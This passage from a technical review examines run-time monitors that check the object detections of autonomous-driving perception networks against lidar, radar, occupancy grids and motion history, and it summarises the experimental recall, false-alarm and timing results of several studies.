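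*CDKF-Track* (2026) goes further by learning the motion and noise terms from data, and it uses a scaling factor to steady the prediction while detections are missing. This may well improve tracking, but in a monitor it adds a learned component of the kind the monitor was supposed to check, because an engineer can no longer tell why the tracker predicted the car would be at 30 metres.

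## How can radar or lidar returns confirm or contradict a detection?

A lidar or radar echo can reveal a car that the detector never reports, which tracking can't do. The monitor has to compare detections with returns from the same place and moment, and it needs a rule for how much weight to give a return or the lack of one.

### Lining up the sensors

A lidar on the roof and a camera behind the windscreen measure from different positions, so the monitor converts their measurements to a common coordinate frame, usually one fixed to the vehicle, before comparing them. The conversion relies on calibration, in which engineers determine each sensor's position and orientation, as well as the camera's focal length and lens distortion.

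*A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses these values to project lidar points onto the camera image, after removing the points on the ground. The points that land inside a detected 2D box give the object's distance. Some of them may come from the background, such as a wall behind a pedestrian, because the object doesn't fill the whole box.

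The position error caused by a small calibration error grows with distance. If the lidar's assumed direction is off by one degree, a point 50 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres to the side, which is more than the width of a pedestrian.

The sensors also rarely measure at the same instant. The racing software pairs two detections only if their timestamps differ by less than a set maximum. On the test vehicle in *CARE* (2026), which had a rotating lidar and one camera, the newest camera evidence was on average 0.11 to 0.14 seconds old when the software used it, and 0.42 seconds old at the 95th percentile. A car approaching at 20 metres per second travels 2 to 3 metres during the average delay and more than 8 metres during the 95th-percentile delay.

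The monitor can extrapolate the older measurement to the time of the newer one, but this usually depends on the detector's own speed estimate. If that estimate is wrong by 3 metres per second, a delay of 0.14 seconds adds about 0.4 metres of position error.

### Laying the boxes over an occupancy grid

An occupancy grid divides the ground into small cells and gives each a probability that something stands in it. Buerkle and colleagues use a grid that covers 100 by 100 metres around the vehicle, with 40,000 cells that each measure 0.5 by 0.5 metres. The software discards lidar points from the road surface and from anything the vehicle can drive under. Each remaining point raises the occupancy probability of the cell it falls in. The whole check uses no neural network and took 18 milliseconds on average on a low-power processor.

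The monitor then enlarges the detector's boxes slightly to allow for measurement noise and lays them over the grid. It flags any box containing no occupied cells as a suspected ghost, and any occupied cell outside all the boxes as a suspected miss.

Buerkle and colleagues express this with two measures. Let P(ζ) be the occupancy probability at position ζ, and let c(ζ, o) be 1 if the enlarged box of object o covers that position and 0 if it does not. Then

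consistency of object o: η(o) = the maximum over all positions ζ of c(ζ, o) · P(ζ)

conflict at position ζ: κ(ζ) = the minimum over all objects o of (1 − c(ζ, o)) · P(ζ)

An object's consistency is the highest occupancy probability under its box. The conflict at a position is zero if any box covers it, and otherwise equals the occupancy probability there. Buerkle and colleagues set both thresholds at 0.8. For example, a detector might report a car and a pedestrian. If the highest probability under the car's box is 0.95, the monitor accepts the car. If no cell under the pedestrian's box exceeds 0.3, the monitor suspects that the pedestrian is a ghost. If a cell a few metres away has a probability of 0.9 and no box covers it, the monitor suspects a miss.

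The consistency measure is lenient because it needs only one occupied cell, so a ghost car passes if its box overlaps a lamp post or the corner of a wall. The conflict measure is too strict. Applied literally, it would flag every hedge and building, because they occupy cells but a detector trained on road users never reports them. A practical monitor has to limit this test to the road ahead or the vehicle's planned path.

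Within that path, the monitor doesn't have to identify the obstacle. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a planner can avoid collisions using the total area that obstacles occupy, without separating them into individual objects or classifying them. Height matters only for deciding whether the vehicle fits underneath. The paper's survey of four fatal crashes suggests that such a basic test could be useful. In three, the automated system did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash attenuator (the cushion in front of a road barrier). In the fourth, the software ignored a pedestrian because its classifications were unstable and had low confidence.

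### The smallest position error the grid must catch

A box in the wrong place leaves the car's real returns uncovered. How far it has to move before the monitor notices depends on the size of the cells, because the grid records only that a return fell somewhere in a cell. In the worst case, the error runs along the cell's diagonal, which is √2 times its side. Buerkle and colleagues estimate the smallest error that the check is guaranteed to detect as

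dx_min = √2 · (cell size + safety margin) + γ · ΔB,

where ΔB is the uncertainty in the position of the box's edge and γ sets how many times that uncertainty the monitor tolerates. With a cell of 0.5 metres and a margin of 0.1 metres, the first part is

√2 · (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.85 metres.

This limit is below the 1 metre that Buerkle and colleagues treat as dangerous, but the object's own uncertainty adds to it. With their γ of 3, if the box's position is uncertain by 10 centimetres in each direction and its size is exact, ΔB is about 0.14 metres and the guaranteed limit rises to 1.27 metres. To stay under 1 metre, the monitor would need to know the box's edge to within 5 centimetres, which is difficult with a camera-based detector.

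Reducing the cell size to 0.2 metres helps, because the first part of the sum falls to 0.42 metres and the edge may be uncertain by up to 0.19 metres, but the grid has 250,000 cells instead of 40,000. The formula describes the worst case, though, and in the paper's tests with 0.5-metre cells the check already caught most errors of 0.7 metres.

All of this applies to errors that place an object too far from the vehicle. For example, a car 4.5 metres long is directly ahead, with its rear bumper 30 metres away. The lidar hits only the rear, so the occupied cells are at 30 metres. If the detector reports the car 2 metres too far away, its box begins at 32 metres and leaves those cells uncovered, which triggers the conflict test. If the detector reports it 2 metres too close, the box runs from 28 to 32.5 metres and still covers the occupied cells, so both tests pass. The box would have to be about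 4.5 metres too close before the real bumper was beyond its far end.

Buerkle and colleagues accept this gap because underestimating the distance to an obstacle makes a vehicle drive more cautiously. Bansal and colleagues likewise treat overestimated distance as the serious error and underestimated distance as a loss of performance. A stricter monitor could close much of the gap by also checking detections against the space that the lidar shows to be empty. The laser beam that reached the bumper at 30 metres must have passed through the air at 28 metres, so no car can be there.

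### What Doppler velocity adds

The grid contains only positions, so it cannot be used to check a reported speed. Radar can, because it measures speed from the frequency shift of its echoes (the Doppler effect). This helps most with constant errors in speed, which are hard to detect from the motion history. If the detector always reports 25 metres per second for a car driving straight away from the radar at 20, the radar measurement will differ from the report by 5 metres per second in every frame.

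The radar measures only the radial component of the velocity, the part along the line between the sensor and the object. For an object moving at speed v, with an angle α between its direction of travel and that line, the radar measures

v · cos(α).

Radar measures an object's speed along the line of sight. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, a stationary radar measures 20 metres per second if the car is heading directly towards it, 10 if the car is moving at 60 degrees to the line of sight, and 0 if it is moving at a right angle. Before comparing the radar's speed with the detector's, the monitor therefore has to project the detector's velocity onto the line of sight and account for the motion of the vehicle carrying the radar.

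Doppler radar measures only radial speed, the speed toward or away from the sensor, so its reading is the same for a cyclist crossing directly ahead at 5 metres per second as for one standing still. A single radar echo therefore cannot confirm the sideways speed that determines whether the cyclist will enter the vehicle's lane, and the monitor still needs the change in position over several frames.

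A moving car's wheels return a spread of Doppler velocities, called a micro-Doppler signature, because the bottom of a rolling tyre is momentarily at rest on the road while the top moves at twice the car's speed. The bodywork returns nearly a single velocity. This difference makes it possible to locate the wheels and, from them, work out the car's orientation.

### Predicting the radar echo from the network's box

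An error in orientation can matter as much as one in position. If a car's reported heading is wrong by 5 degrees, its predicted position after 20 metres of travel is 1.7 metres off to the side. In *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026) check the heading by comparing the radar's measurements with those expected if the network's box were right. They designed the method for the moments before a crash, when there may be no time to build up a track, so it works on a single frame.

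The network supplies the centre, length, width and heading of a car. The check divides this box into squares of 10 centimetres and looks at the outer 30 centimetres along each side, roughly the depth from which a car reflects radar waves. A physical model then calculates an expected radar signature:

1. It works out from the heading which sides of the car face the radar.
2. It estimates how strongly each square reflects. The echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance and changes with the angle of the surface, and the model gives wheels and bodywork different reflectivities.
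3. It estimates how many returns each square should produce. For the radar in the experiment, a square of bodywork at 10 metres starts from about half a return. Wheel squares get extra returns, because the radar separates echoes that have different velocities.

The check also sorts the real returns into the same squares. Along each side, this gives expected and measured profiles of the number of returns, their strength, and their distance from their centre.

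Engert and colleagues compare two profiles using the Wasserstein distance. Each profile can be pictured as a row of heaps of earth, with the same total weight in both rows. The distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. If the model expects all returns in the first square along a side and they all arrive in the second, the distance is 1. If they all arrive in the eighth, it is 7. Comparing each square only with its counterpart would rate both cases as equally bad, although the first is off by only 10 centimetres and the second by 70.

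The check repeats the calculation for 21 headings, spanning 10 degrees on either side of the network's estimate. For each of the three kinds of profile, it scales the distances so that the best candidate gets 0 and the worst gets 1. It then adds the three scaled distances for each heading and selects the heading with the lowest sum. In one frame, the network's heading scored about 1.7. The lowest-scoring heading was 6 degrees away, and the box rotated to that heading visibly fitted the returns better.

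On 1,192 real radar frames that played no part in the method's development, the results were:

| | Network alone | With the physical check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean heading error | 3.50° | 2.84° |
| Median heading error | 2.24° | 1.84° |
| Frames wrong by less than 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Frames wrong by 5° or more | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| Error that 95% of frames stay below | 11.16° | 9.37° |

The mean and spread of the errors both fell by about 19%. The reduction in large errors is probably the most useful, because large errors most distort predictions of where the car will go.

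The method has limits as a monitor. The score ranks headings but doesn't show whether any of them fits well, because the scaling always gives the best candidate a 0. Even a ghost would receive a best heading, so the published version corrects boxes but gives no basis for rejecting one. The physical model is also imprecise. When Engert and colleagues gave it the true headings of 7,324 other frames, it moved them by 3.35 degrees on average, almost as much as the network's own mean error. A monitor that flagged every disagreement of a few degrees would produce many false alarms.

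The network under test and the check use the same radar returns, so a disagreement can reveal that the network misread the returns, but a fault in the radar would affect both. All recordings show one car in an indoor hall, with a stationary radar and a maximum range of 25 metres. Engert and colleagues also tuned the model to that radar. Nobody has shown that the improvement carries over to a moving vehicle in traffic.

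### Does a car fit the lidar points?

Rejecting ghosts is the purpose of a checker from 2022. Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner (2022), in *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization*, take the cars that a camera-based network called MonoRUn reports and test each one against lidar points and the camera image. They express every mismatch as an energy, a number that is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. Four energies go into the sum:

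- **Shape.** How far are the lidar points inside the box from the surface of a typical car? The typical shape comes from a library of computer models.
- **Silhouette.** Does the outline of that shape, projected into the image, match the outline that a second neural network draws around the car?
- **Height.** How far above or below the road is the bottom of the box?
- **Rotation.** Is the car standing upright on the road?

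The checker first runs the tests that take little computation. It discards a reported car if its dimensions are implausible, if the box contains too few lidar points, if the second network found no outline there, or if the height and rotation energies are too high. The height energy is the square of the distance from the ground, so the limit of 0.5 used in the experiments rejects a car more than about 70 centimetres above the road. The same limit on rotation is very loose, because the rotation energy is (1 − the cosine of the tilt)², which reaches 0.5 only when the car is tilted by 73 degrees.

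For the remaining cars, the checker adjusts position, orientation and shape to minimize the total energy. One round is not always enough, because the adjustable shape can sometimes fit a truck that the network has labelled as a car. A second round therefore puts much more weight on the shape standing properly on the road. For a real car, the fit hardly changes because it already meets this requirement. For a truck, the shape can meet it only by fitting the lidar points less well, so the shape energy rises and the checker can detect the wrong label.

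Vivekanandan and colleagues chose the threshold using an artificial set of correct and deliberately displaced boxes, then tested the checker on KITTI. They report significantly fewer ghosts than MonoRUn produces alone, but they show this in precision curves and give no percentage. The checker also rejected some correct detections of cars because of motion artefacts and noise in the lidar data. It took 680 milliseconds per sample on an ordinary processor, and a camera running at ten frames a second delivers almost seven new images in that time. The height, size and point-count tests may be more practical for a run-time monitor because they don't need the computationally intensive optimisation.

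Lidar points can fit a car shape well even when no car is there. *AmodalBox* (2026), which labels recordings automatically by fitting car shapes to lidar points, describes a false detection in which the points came from a flat pane of glass. The pane resembled the side of a vehicle closely enough for the car shape to align with it.

Glass can also produce lidar points where there is no surface. The laser beam reflects off the pane, hits a pedestrian and returns by the same route, so the lidar places the pedestrian behind the glass. In the recordings of *Ghost-FWL* (2026), a detector using ordinarily processed lidar data reported 67.9% of such reflections as pedestrians. After software removed the false points using the full returning light signal, the figure fell to 1.34%. An occupancy grid built from the uncleaned points would have confirmed these false detections, because the cells behind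 the glass contained returns.

### Combining object lists when a sensor may not know

Some systems compare object lists instead of raw returns. A system can build such a list from lidar points without a neural network. The fallback in *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and applies fixed size rules, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

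If a car appears in the camera's object list but not in the lidar's, the monitor has to determine whether the lidar had a clear view and found nothing or had its view blocked, for example by a bus. Geissler and colleagues distinguish these cases with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence in which each source divides a total belief of 1 among three states: the object exists, it does not exist, or its existence is unknown.

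They designed their method for networks of roadside sensors, but the calculation is the same on a vehicle. For each reported object, it multiplies several factors between 0 and 1. Some factors describe the sensor's ability to observe the object: its general trustworthiness, whether the object is within its field of view, and whether another object blocks the line of sight. A low value for any of these moves belief to "unknown". The other factors describe how credible the object is: how well established its track is, whether it is on the road, and whether its size and speed are physically possible. Low values for these move belief to "does not exist". For example, an object 3.5 metres off the road gets a road factor of about 0.37.

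If a sensor does not report an object that should be in its clear view, the method assigns all of the sensor's trust to "does not exist". If the object is hidden or outside the sensor's view, the method assigns a belief of 1 to "unknown".

Suppose a camera with a trust of 0.9 has just started a track of a car, which gives a track factor of 0.9, and all other factors are 1. The beliefs from the camera are

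exists: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81; does not exist: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09; unknown: 0.10.

A lidar with a trust of 0.8 has a clear view of the place and reports nothing:

exists: 0; does not exist: 0.80; unknown: 0.20.

Dempster's rule multiplies every belief from one sensor by every belief from the other. "Exists" combined with "unknown" counts as "exists", and likewise for "does not exist". "Exists" combined with "does not exist" is a contradiction, which the rule throws away:

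- exists: 0.81 × 0.20 = 0.162
- does not exist: 0.09 × 0.80 + 0.09 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.170
- unknown: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020
- contradiction: 0.81 × 0.80 = 0.648

The remaining three numbers add up to 0.352, and dividing each by that sum makes them add up to 1 again. To obtain a single probability of existence, Geissler and colleagues add half of the "unknown" belief to the belief in "exists". The result depends strongly on what the lidar was able to see:

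| Lidar | Exists | Does not exist | Unknown | Probability of existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| also starts a track of the car | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| has its view blocked | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| has a clear view and reports nothing | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.49 |

An object that no sensor can judge would have a probability of 0.5, practically the same as in the last row, so an ordinary probability cannot separate the two situations. The "unknown" belief distinguishes them because it is 1 when no sensor can see the place and 0.06 when two sensors contradict each other.

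For a monitor, the discarded contradiction of 0.648 seems more useful than the combined probability. It directly measures how much the sensors disagree, but the rule removes it before the result reaches the planner. The rule also assumes that the sensors supply independent evidence, so if two sensors made the same mistake, the rule would increase the combined belief in it.

The method depends on knowing what blocks the view, which it infers from the objects the sensors have reported. A ghost detection in front of a real pedestrian could therefore cause the method to label a genuine miss as "unknown".

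Even a strong contradiction doesn't show which sensor is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about cameras and radars and suggests also checking each sensor's history, since the faulty sensor's output may not fit how the scene was developing. In a simulation by Geissler and colleagues, one of twelve roadside radars confirmed tracks too easily and produced ghosts, which are tracks of objects that don't exist. Its two neighbours were working properly, but their rate of recorded misses rose because they didn't confirm the ghosts.

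### What a missing return proves

A lidar return shows that the beam hit something. A missing return is evidence that nothing is there only under certain conditions. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), which applies lidar to air taxis, gives two. A beam that hits a solid surface within a known range must always produce a return, and every surface that matters must be too large to fit between neighbouring beams.

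An object may reflect too little laser light back to the lidar to produce a return. A black car may absorb most of the light, as in the KITTI example that Motro and Ghosh describe, and a smooth surface at an angle can reflect the beam away from the sensor.

The gaps between lidar beams widen with distance. If neighbouring beams are one degree apart, the gap is 0.35 metres high at 20 metres and 0.87 metres at 50 metres, enough to fit a small child or a fallen motorcycle. *Perception Simplex* (2022) therefore calculates the minimum height of a detectable obstacle as a function of its distance.

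Bansal and colleagues show how engineers could use such a limit to cap a vehicle's speed. They start from the smallest obstacle the vehicle must detect, calculate the distance within which a lidar beam is certain to hit it, and derive the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop in that distance. With beams one degree apart, a beam is certain to hit an obstacle 1 metre high within about 57 metres. A vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in that distance from 25 metres per second. For an obstacle 10 centimetres high, as in their example, the distance falls to 5.7 metres and the speed to about 6 metres per second. These figures are optimistic, because the software may need more than one return to distinguish an obstacle from the ground.

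Occlusion is sometimes harmless, as in Bansal and colleagues' example of a low wall between the vehicle and oncoming traffic. A vehicle that detects and avoids the wall also avoids the cars completely hidden behind it. This holds only while the hidden objects stay there. A pedestrian behind a parked van, for example, may step out at any moment.

How often a lidar-based detector fails to confirm a real object depends mainly on what the object is. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately over nuScenes recordings with 187,544 labelled objects and noted which of the two found each one. Their counts make it possible to work out how many of the objects found by the camera detector were missing from the lidar detector's list:

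| Object | Found by the camera detector | Of these, missed by the lidar detector |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 49% | 6% |
| Car | 57% | 9% |
| Pedestrian | 42% | 33% |
| Traffic cone | 47% | 36% |
| Bicycle | 36% | 40% |

A missing lidar detection is weak evidence against a pedestrian that a camera reports, but fairly strong evidence against a truck. Suppose that 95% of the pedestrians and trucks the camera detector reports are real, and that the lidar detector never confirms a false detection. If the lidar detector finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives an 86% probability that a reported pedestrian is real and a 53% probability that a reported truck is. A monitor that rejected every detection the lidar didn't confirm would discard a third of the real pedestrians the camera had found.

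These figures overstate the problem for a check on raw lidar returns, because they come from a neural network that processes lidar data. The lidar may well have hit a pedestrian whom the network failed to recognise. The test also counted an object as missed if the reported box overlapped the true one too little. But an occupancy grid also has little evidence when only a few points hit an object. Cao and colleagues find that long distance and few points together worsen detection by more than the sum of their separate effects.

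Radar returns can also be missing because the radar's software discarded them. Road signs, guard rails, bridges and manhole covers reflect radar waves, and many automotive radars cannot measure height well enough to distinguish a bridge over the road from a car on it. To avoid braking for such objects, the software may discard returns from anything stationary. For a vehicle driving at 20 metres per second, a bridge ahead and a stopped car ahead both approach at 20 metres per second, so a filter based on Doppler velocity alone removes both. Such a filter could also remove a pedestrian crossing directly ahead at a right angle, because the pedestrian's own movement is neither toward nor away from the radar. If the monitor receives only the filtered list, the absence of a stopped car from it is not evidence that the road is clear.

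## How well do the checks perform in experiments?

To measure a monitor's recall, researchers need a complete list of the errors it should have caught. They can create one by deliberately adding errors to correct data, such as the human labels of a driving recording. The counts are then exact, but the researchers also choose how large the errors are, how often they occur and how long they last. Alternatively, they can run a real neural network and use the errors it makes. These are more realistic, but somebody has to find them, and some researchers have checked only whether the alarms were justified.

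### Position errors added to correct data

Buerkle and colleagues tested their grid and motion-history checks mainly in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The monitor received simulated lidar data and, in place of a neural network's output, the simulator's own list of objects, in which the researchers had moved some objects or changed their speeds. One scene was a residential street where pedestrians crossed at random, and the other was an urban intersection with pedestrians, cars and other vehicles. Each test covered more than 1,000 object states, a state being one object at one moment.

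In the first test, Buerkle and colleagues moved objects away from the vehicle by the same distance in every frame. With 0.2-metre cells, the grid check found over 90% of the errors once they reached 0.4 metres, while with 0.5-metre cells the errors had to reach 0.7 metres. Both values are below the 1 metre that they consider dangerous. The history check could not detect these errors, because a pedestrian who is always 2 metres too far away moves just as plausibly as one in the right place.

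In the second test, the researchers shifted each object at random, with a fixed probability in every frame. The history check now did well, finding more than 95% of the shifts above 0.4 metres when shifts were rare. Its recall fell as the probability rose, because the check reacts to jumps and misses a shifted frame if the frames before and after it have the same shift. If frames are shifted independently, both neighbours are shifted 1% of the time when the probability is 10%, and 64% of the time when it is 80%. In the latter case, the check can catch at most 36% of the errors.

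The 95% figure therefore depends on isolated errors, and a detector's position errors may well come in runs, as its misses do.

At the intersection, the grid check's recall levelled off at about 90% because the lidar could not see some of the shifted objects. Buerkle and colleagues expect higher recall in practice, because the simulator's list included completely hidden cars, which a real detector would not report. This is convincing for fully hidden objects, but detectors do report partly hidden ones. Recall also levelled off at about 90% when the researchers shifted labelled objects in nuScenes and compared them with the real lidar data, which they attribute to both partial and full occlusion.

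### Speed errors

For the speed tests, Buerkle and colleagues changed the reported speed of objects but not their direction. The history check reliably found transient errors above 2 metres per second, close to the limit expected from its acceleration test. It found constant errors only above 6 metres per second, twice the 3 metres per second that the researchers regard as dangerous. If the car ahead drives at 10 metres per second and the detector always reports 15, the vehicle may follow too closely without an alarm from the monitor. As expected, the grid check found no speed errors.

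The two checks complement each other because they use different evidence. The grid check compares an object's position with lidar returns from the same moment, so it can detect an error however long it lasts, provided the lidar can hit the object. The history check also covers speeds and objects hidden from the lidar because it compares an object with its recent past, but it only works if the error changes from frame to frame.

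For example, if a car is hidden behind a van and the detector misplaces it for a single frame, the grid has no returns from the car, but the history check can detect the jump.

### False alarms and computing time

To measure false alarms, Buerkle and colleagues added random noise to the correct positions in the pedestrian scene. The grid check raised no false alarms until the noise reached about 0.3 metres, and the history check's false-alarm rate stayed below 0.5%.

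This robustness probably makes the grid check less sensitive. According to Buerkle and colleagues' formula, the smallest error the check is certain to detect rises from 0.85 to about 2.1 metres with half-metre cells and an uncertainty of 0.3 metres in each direction. The result of 0.7 metres therefore seems to require a detector whose position uncertainty is much smaller than 0.3 metres.

If the false-alarm rate of 0.5% applies to every object in every frame, a vehicle that tracks 30 objects at ten frames a second could average 1.5 false alarms per second. Buerkle and colleagues report a precision above 90%, but this is much easier to achieve in a test that adds errors to a large share of the objects. A check that finds 95% of errors and wrongly flags 0.5% of correct objects has a precision of about 95% when one object in ten is wrong, but only 16% when one in a thousand is.

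Computing time is less of a concern. On the low-power processor that took 18 milliseconds for the grid check, the history check took another 13 milliseconds for about 30 objects. The total of 31 milliseconds is well within the 100 milliseconds between frames. Both check times are averages, though, and a safety engineer would also want the worst case. The history check was written in Python and not optimised, so it could probably run faster.

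### From added errors to a network's own errors

Chen and colleagues tested their monitor in both ways. They divided each image into 54 regions and built the monitor's dictionary of normal positions and sizes from eleven KITTI recordings, keeping other recordings for the tests. First they randomly changed labels and boxes in the correct data. Then they ran Faster R-CNN, a standard image detector, on five recordings and checked every alarm by hand. The last two columns below give the totals for these five recordings.

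| Type of alarm | Added errors found | Precision on added errors | True and false alarms on the network's output | Precision on the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | 27 of 34 | 84% | 4 and 0 | 100% |
| Wrong size | 47 of 50 | 89% | 42 and 8 | 84% |
| Lost object | 109 of 112 | 92% | 486 and 79 | 86% |
| Changed class | 180 of 180 | 99% | 153 and 14 | 92% |

On the network's own output, 685 of 786 alarms (87%) were justified. Precision on lost objects and changed classes was somewhat lower than in the first test, and the mix of errors was very different. Lost objects made up 30% of the errors that Chen and colleagues added but 71% of the justified alarms on Faster R-CNN, while wrong locations almost disappeared. A monitor's average performance on added errors can therefore be a misleading guide to its performance on a real detector.

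Nobody counted the errors that Faster R-CNN made without triggering an alarm, so the real network's recall is unknown and can't be compared with the high recall in the second column. The perfect score for changed classes is also less impressive than it looks, because a random change to a correct label nearly always creates a difference between frames. If a detector calls the same van a car in every frame, there is no difference for the check to detect.

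The location and size rules don't have this weakness, because they used one frame at a time in these tests. In one example, the detector labelled a traffic light as a van. The training data contained no van that small in that part of the image, so the monitor could have raised the alarm even if the detector had kept repeating the error. Chen and colleagues blame their small selection of training recordings for the relatively low precision on locations.

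Their monitor took between 39 and 72 milliseconds per frame on average, depending on the recording, and 155 milliseconds in the worst case. At ten frames a second, a new frame arrives every 100 milliseconds, so in the worst case the monitor would not finish before the next one. Most of the time went into tracking, which used image features rather than box positions alone. A simpler tracker would be faster, and they also suggest letting the monitor report a time-out and continue with the next frame.

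### Precision without recall

Kang and colleagues ran their rules, which they call model assertions, on the output of real networks. For each rule, they drew 50 alarms at random and checked by hand whether the network's output was wrong.

- The flicker rule was right in 48 cases and the brief-appearance rule in 44. Both checked SSD, an image detector trained on still pictures, on street video.
- A rule that flags three heavily overlapping vehicle boxes was right in all 50.
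- A rule that camera and lidar detectors must agree was right in 49. It ran on vehicles in nuScenes.
- The consistency rules for faces in television news and for heart recordings were right in all 50.

Because these samples are small, the true precision of the brief-appearance rule could plausibly be from 76% to 94%. Its six failures, the cases with wrong identifiers, would be false alarms on the road.

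Weak detectors probably improved the rules' results. On nuScenes, the camera detector had a mean average precision of 10.6 out of 100, so whenever it disagreed with the lidar detector, at least one of them was very likely wrong. Better detectors would make fewer errors for the rules to find, but imperfect calibration and blocked views would still cause disagreements. The television recordings were also a favourable test, because the researchers who supplied them already knew they were problematic.

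The rules found errors that a confidence threshold would have let through. Kang and colleagues took the ten most confident errors that each video rule found, and some ranked around the 94th percentile of all boxes by confidence. A car that the detector missed has no confidence score because it has no box, so for the flicker rule they used the average confidence of the surrounding boxes. That average shows that the detector was sure of the car just before and after the gap, but not how sure it was during the gap.

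Fifty justified alarms don't show how many errors a rule missed. Kang and colleagues measured recall, the share of all errors that a rule finds, only in a side experiment on human labels. They checked all 469 objects that a labelling company had labelled in 1,000 frames and found 32 wrong classes. A rule that an object must keep its class across frames found four of these, or 12.5%. The frames were a random sample from a long video, so many objects may have appeared only once, which would leave the rule nothing to compare. Recall on a detector's continuous output could be much higher, but the paper doesn't measure it.

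Hand-written rules also find only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes Fixy, a program meant to reduce this limitation. Users name quantities such as a box's volume or speed, and Fixy learns their usual values from existing data. It then ranks unusual cases for an expert to review, so it suits recordings better than a moving vehicle.

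### Real misses on labelled recordings

Labelled recordings allow researchers to count a real detector's misses as well as its ghosts. In *Safe Perception*, Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) used recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft to test a lidar monitor on PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in lidar data. They considered only the part of the road within 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side, where an object could soon endanger the vehicle. This area contained 3,046 labelled objects. Any overlap with a label counted as a detection, so the test measured whether the detector had found an object, regardless of how accurately it had placed the box.

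The monitor keeps every lidar point that is clearly above the road but low enough for the vehicle to hit. It uses two neural networks, one for lidar data and one for camera images, to decide whether to keep doubtful points, such as those just above the road surface. The networks cannot delete points already accepted because of their height. The monitor builds an occupancy grid from the remaining points and compares it with the detector's boxes.

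PointPillars' errors depended heavily on its confidence threshold, but the monitor reduced the misses to four at every setting:

| Confidence threshold | Misses, PointPillars alone | Ghosts, PointPillars alone | Misses with the monitor | Ghosts with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 4 | 179 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 | 4 | 124 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 4 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 4 | 58 |

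The four remaining objects were mostly hidden, and in each case the monitor had detected another car between them and the vehicle. The misses that the monitor caught were more worrying. At a threshold of 0.3, PointPillars missed a clearly visible cyclist, and changing the threshold by only 0.1 could make it miss a truck directly ahead.

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor recovered 86 missed objects but added a net 53 ghosts. Causes included low branches, bushes beside the road and spray behind a car. At 0.3, it recovered 30 objects and added 40 ghosts. At 0.1, the number of ghosts fell because the monitor also rejected boxes that had no lidar returns.

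Buerkle and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 2%. This is the share of false detections among everything the monitor marked as an obstacle, including the thousands of objects PointPillars had found by itself. The share was far higher among the objects the monitor added to the list.

Neural networks also contributed more to the result than the design suggests. The height rule alone missed 15 objects and produced 41 false reports. At a more sensitive setting, it missed only 4 objects but produced 539 false reports. With the two networks added, the monitor missed 4 and produced 59. Buerkle and colleagues argue that the networks cannot compromise safety because they cannot delete clear obstacles. This is true of the objects that the height rule finds, but the monitor depends on the networks being right to find the other 11 without hundreds of false reports.

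The test was also somewhat easy for the networks that used lidar, because the test set was about 5% of the frames from each drive and the training set contained other frames from the same drives. PointPillars and the monitor's lidar network might perform worse on an unfamiliar road. The monitor and PointPillars used the same lidar, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when that sensor fails.

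### A monitor on a model car

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment with a monitor on a one-eighth-scale model car. One neural network processed images from a stereo camera, and another processed data from a small lidar camera. The monitor calculated a safety zone in front of the car and checked that each object in the zone had a similar class, size and distance in both networks' object lists.

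They tried three scenes, all with a stationary car and stationary objects:

1. A wooden dummy stood outside the zone, and only the lidar network detected it. The monitor correctly ignored the difference.
2. The dummy stood inside the zone, and again only the lidar network detected it. The monitor reported an inconsistency.
3. A traffic light stood inside the zone, and both networks detected it. The monitor reported agreement.

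These scenes show that the software works as designed, but three cases are too few to calculate recall or a false-alarm rate. Aslam and colleagues also placed the objects so that the networks would agree or disagree, much as other researchers add errors to a list. The two channels weren't fully separate, because both networks produced only flat image boxes and the software used the lidar camera's measurements to calculate distances for both lists. If that sensor had measured a distance wrongly, both lists could have contained the same error.

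### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to report both recall and false alarms for a tracking or cross-sensor check on a current detector in real driving, though several recent ones cover part of this.

In 2026, Aslam and colleagues moved their monitor to a full-size test vehicle with three lidars and four cameras on its roof. They demonstrated it in a scenario where the camera and lidar networks disagreed. This again shows that the comparison works, but not how often it catches errors. Engert and colleagues reported precise measurements for their radar check the same year, but for a stationary radar in a hall. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) proposes a learned monitor that uses the positions, speeds and headings of tracked objects to find anomalous ones.

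The most informative recent figures on real misses come from *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, October 2026), which tested a monitor on CenterPoint, the lidar detector whose flicker Wang and colleagues measured. The monitor is a neural network that looks for signs of a miss in CenterPoint's internal values over four frames, so it isn't a plausibility check on the output. But the test includes every labelled miss and measures false alarms at several levels of recall, which many other tests don't do.

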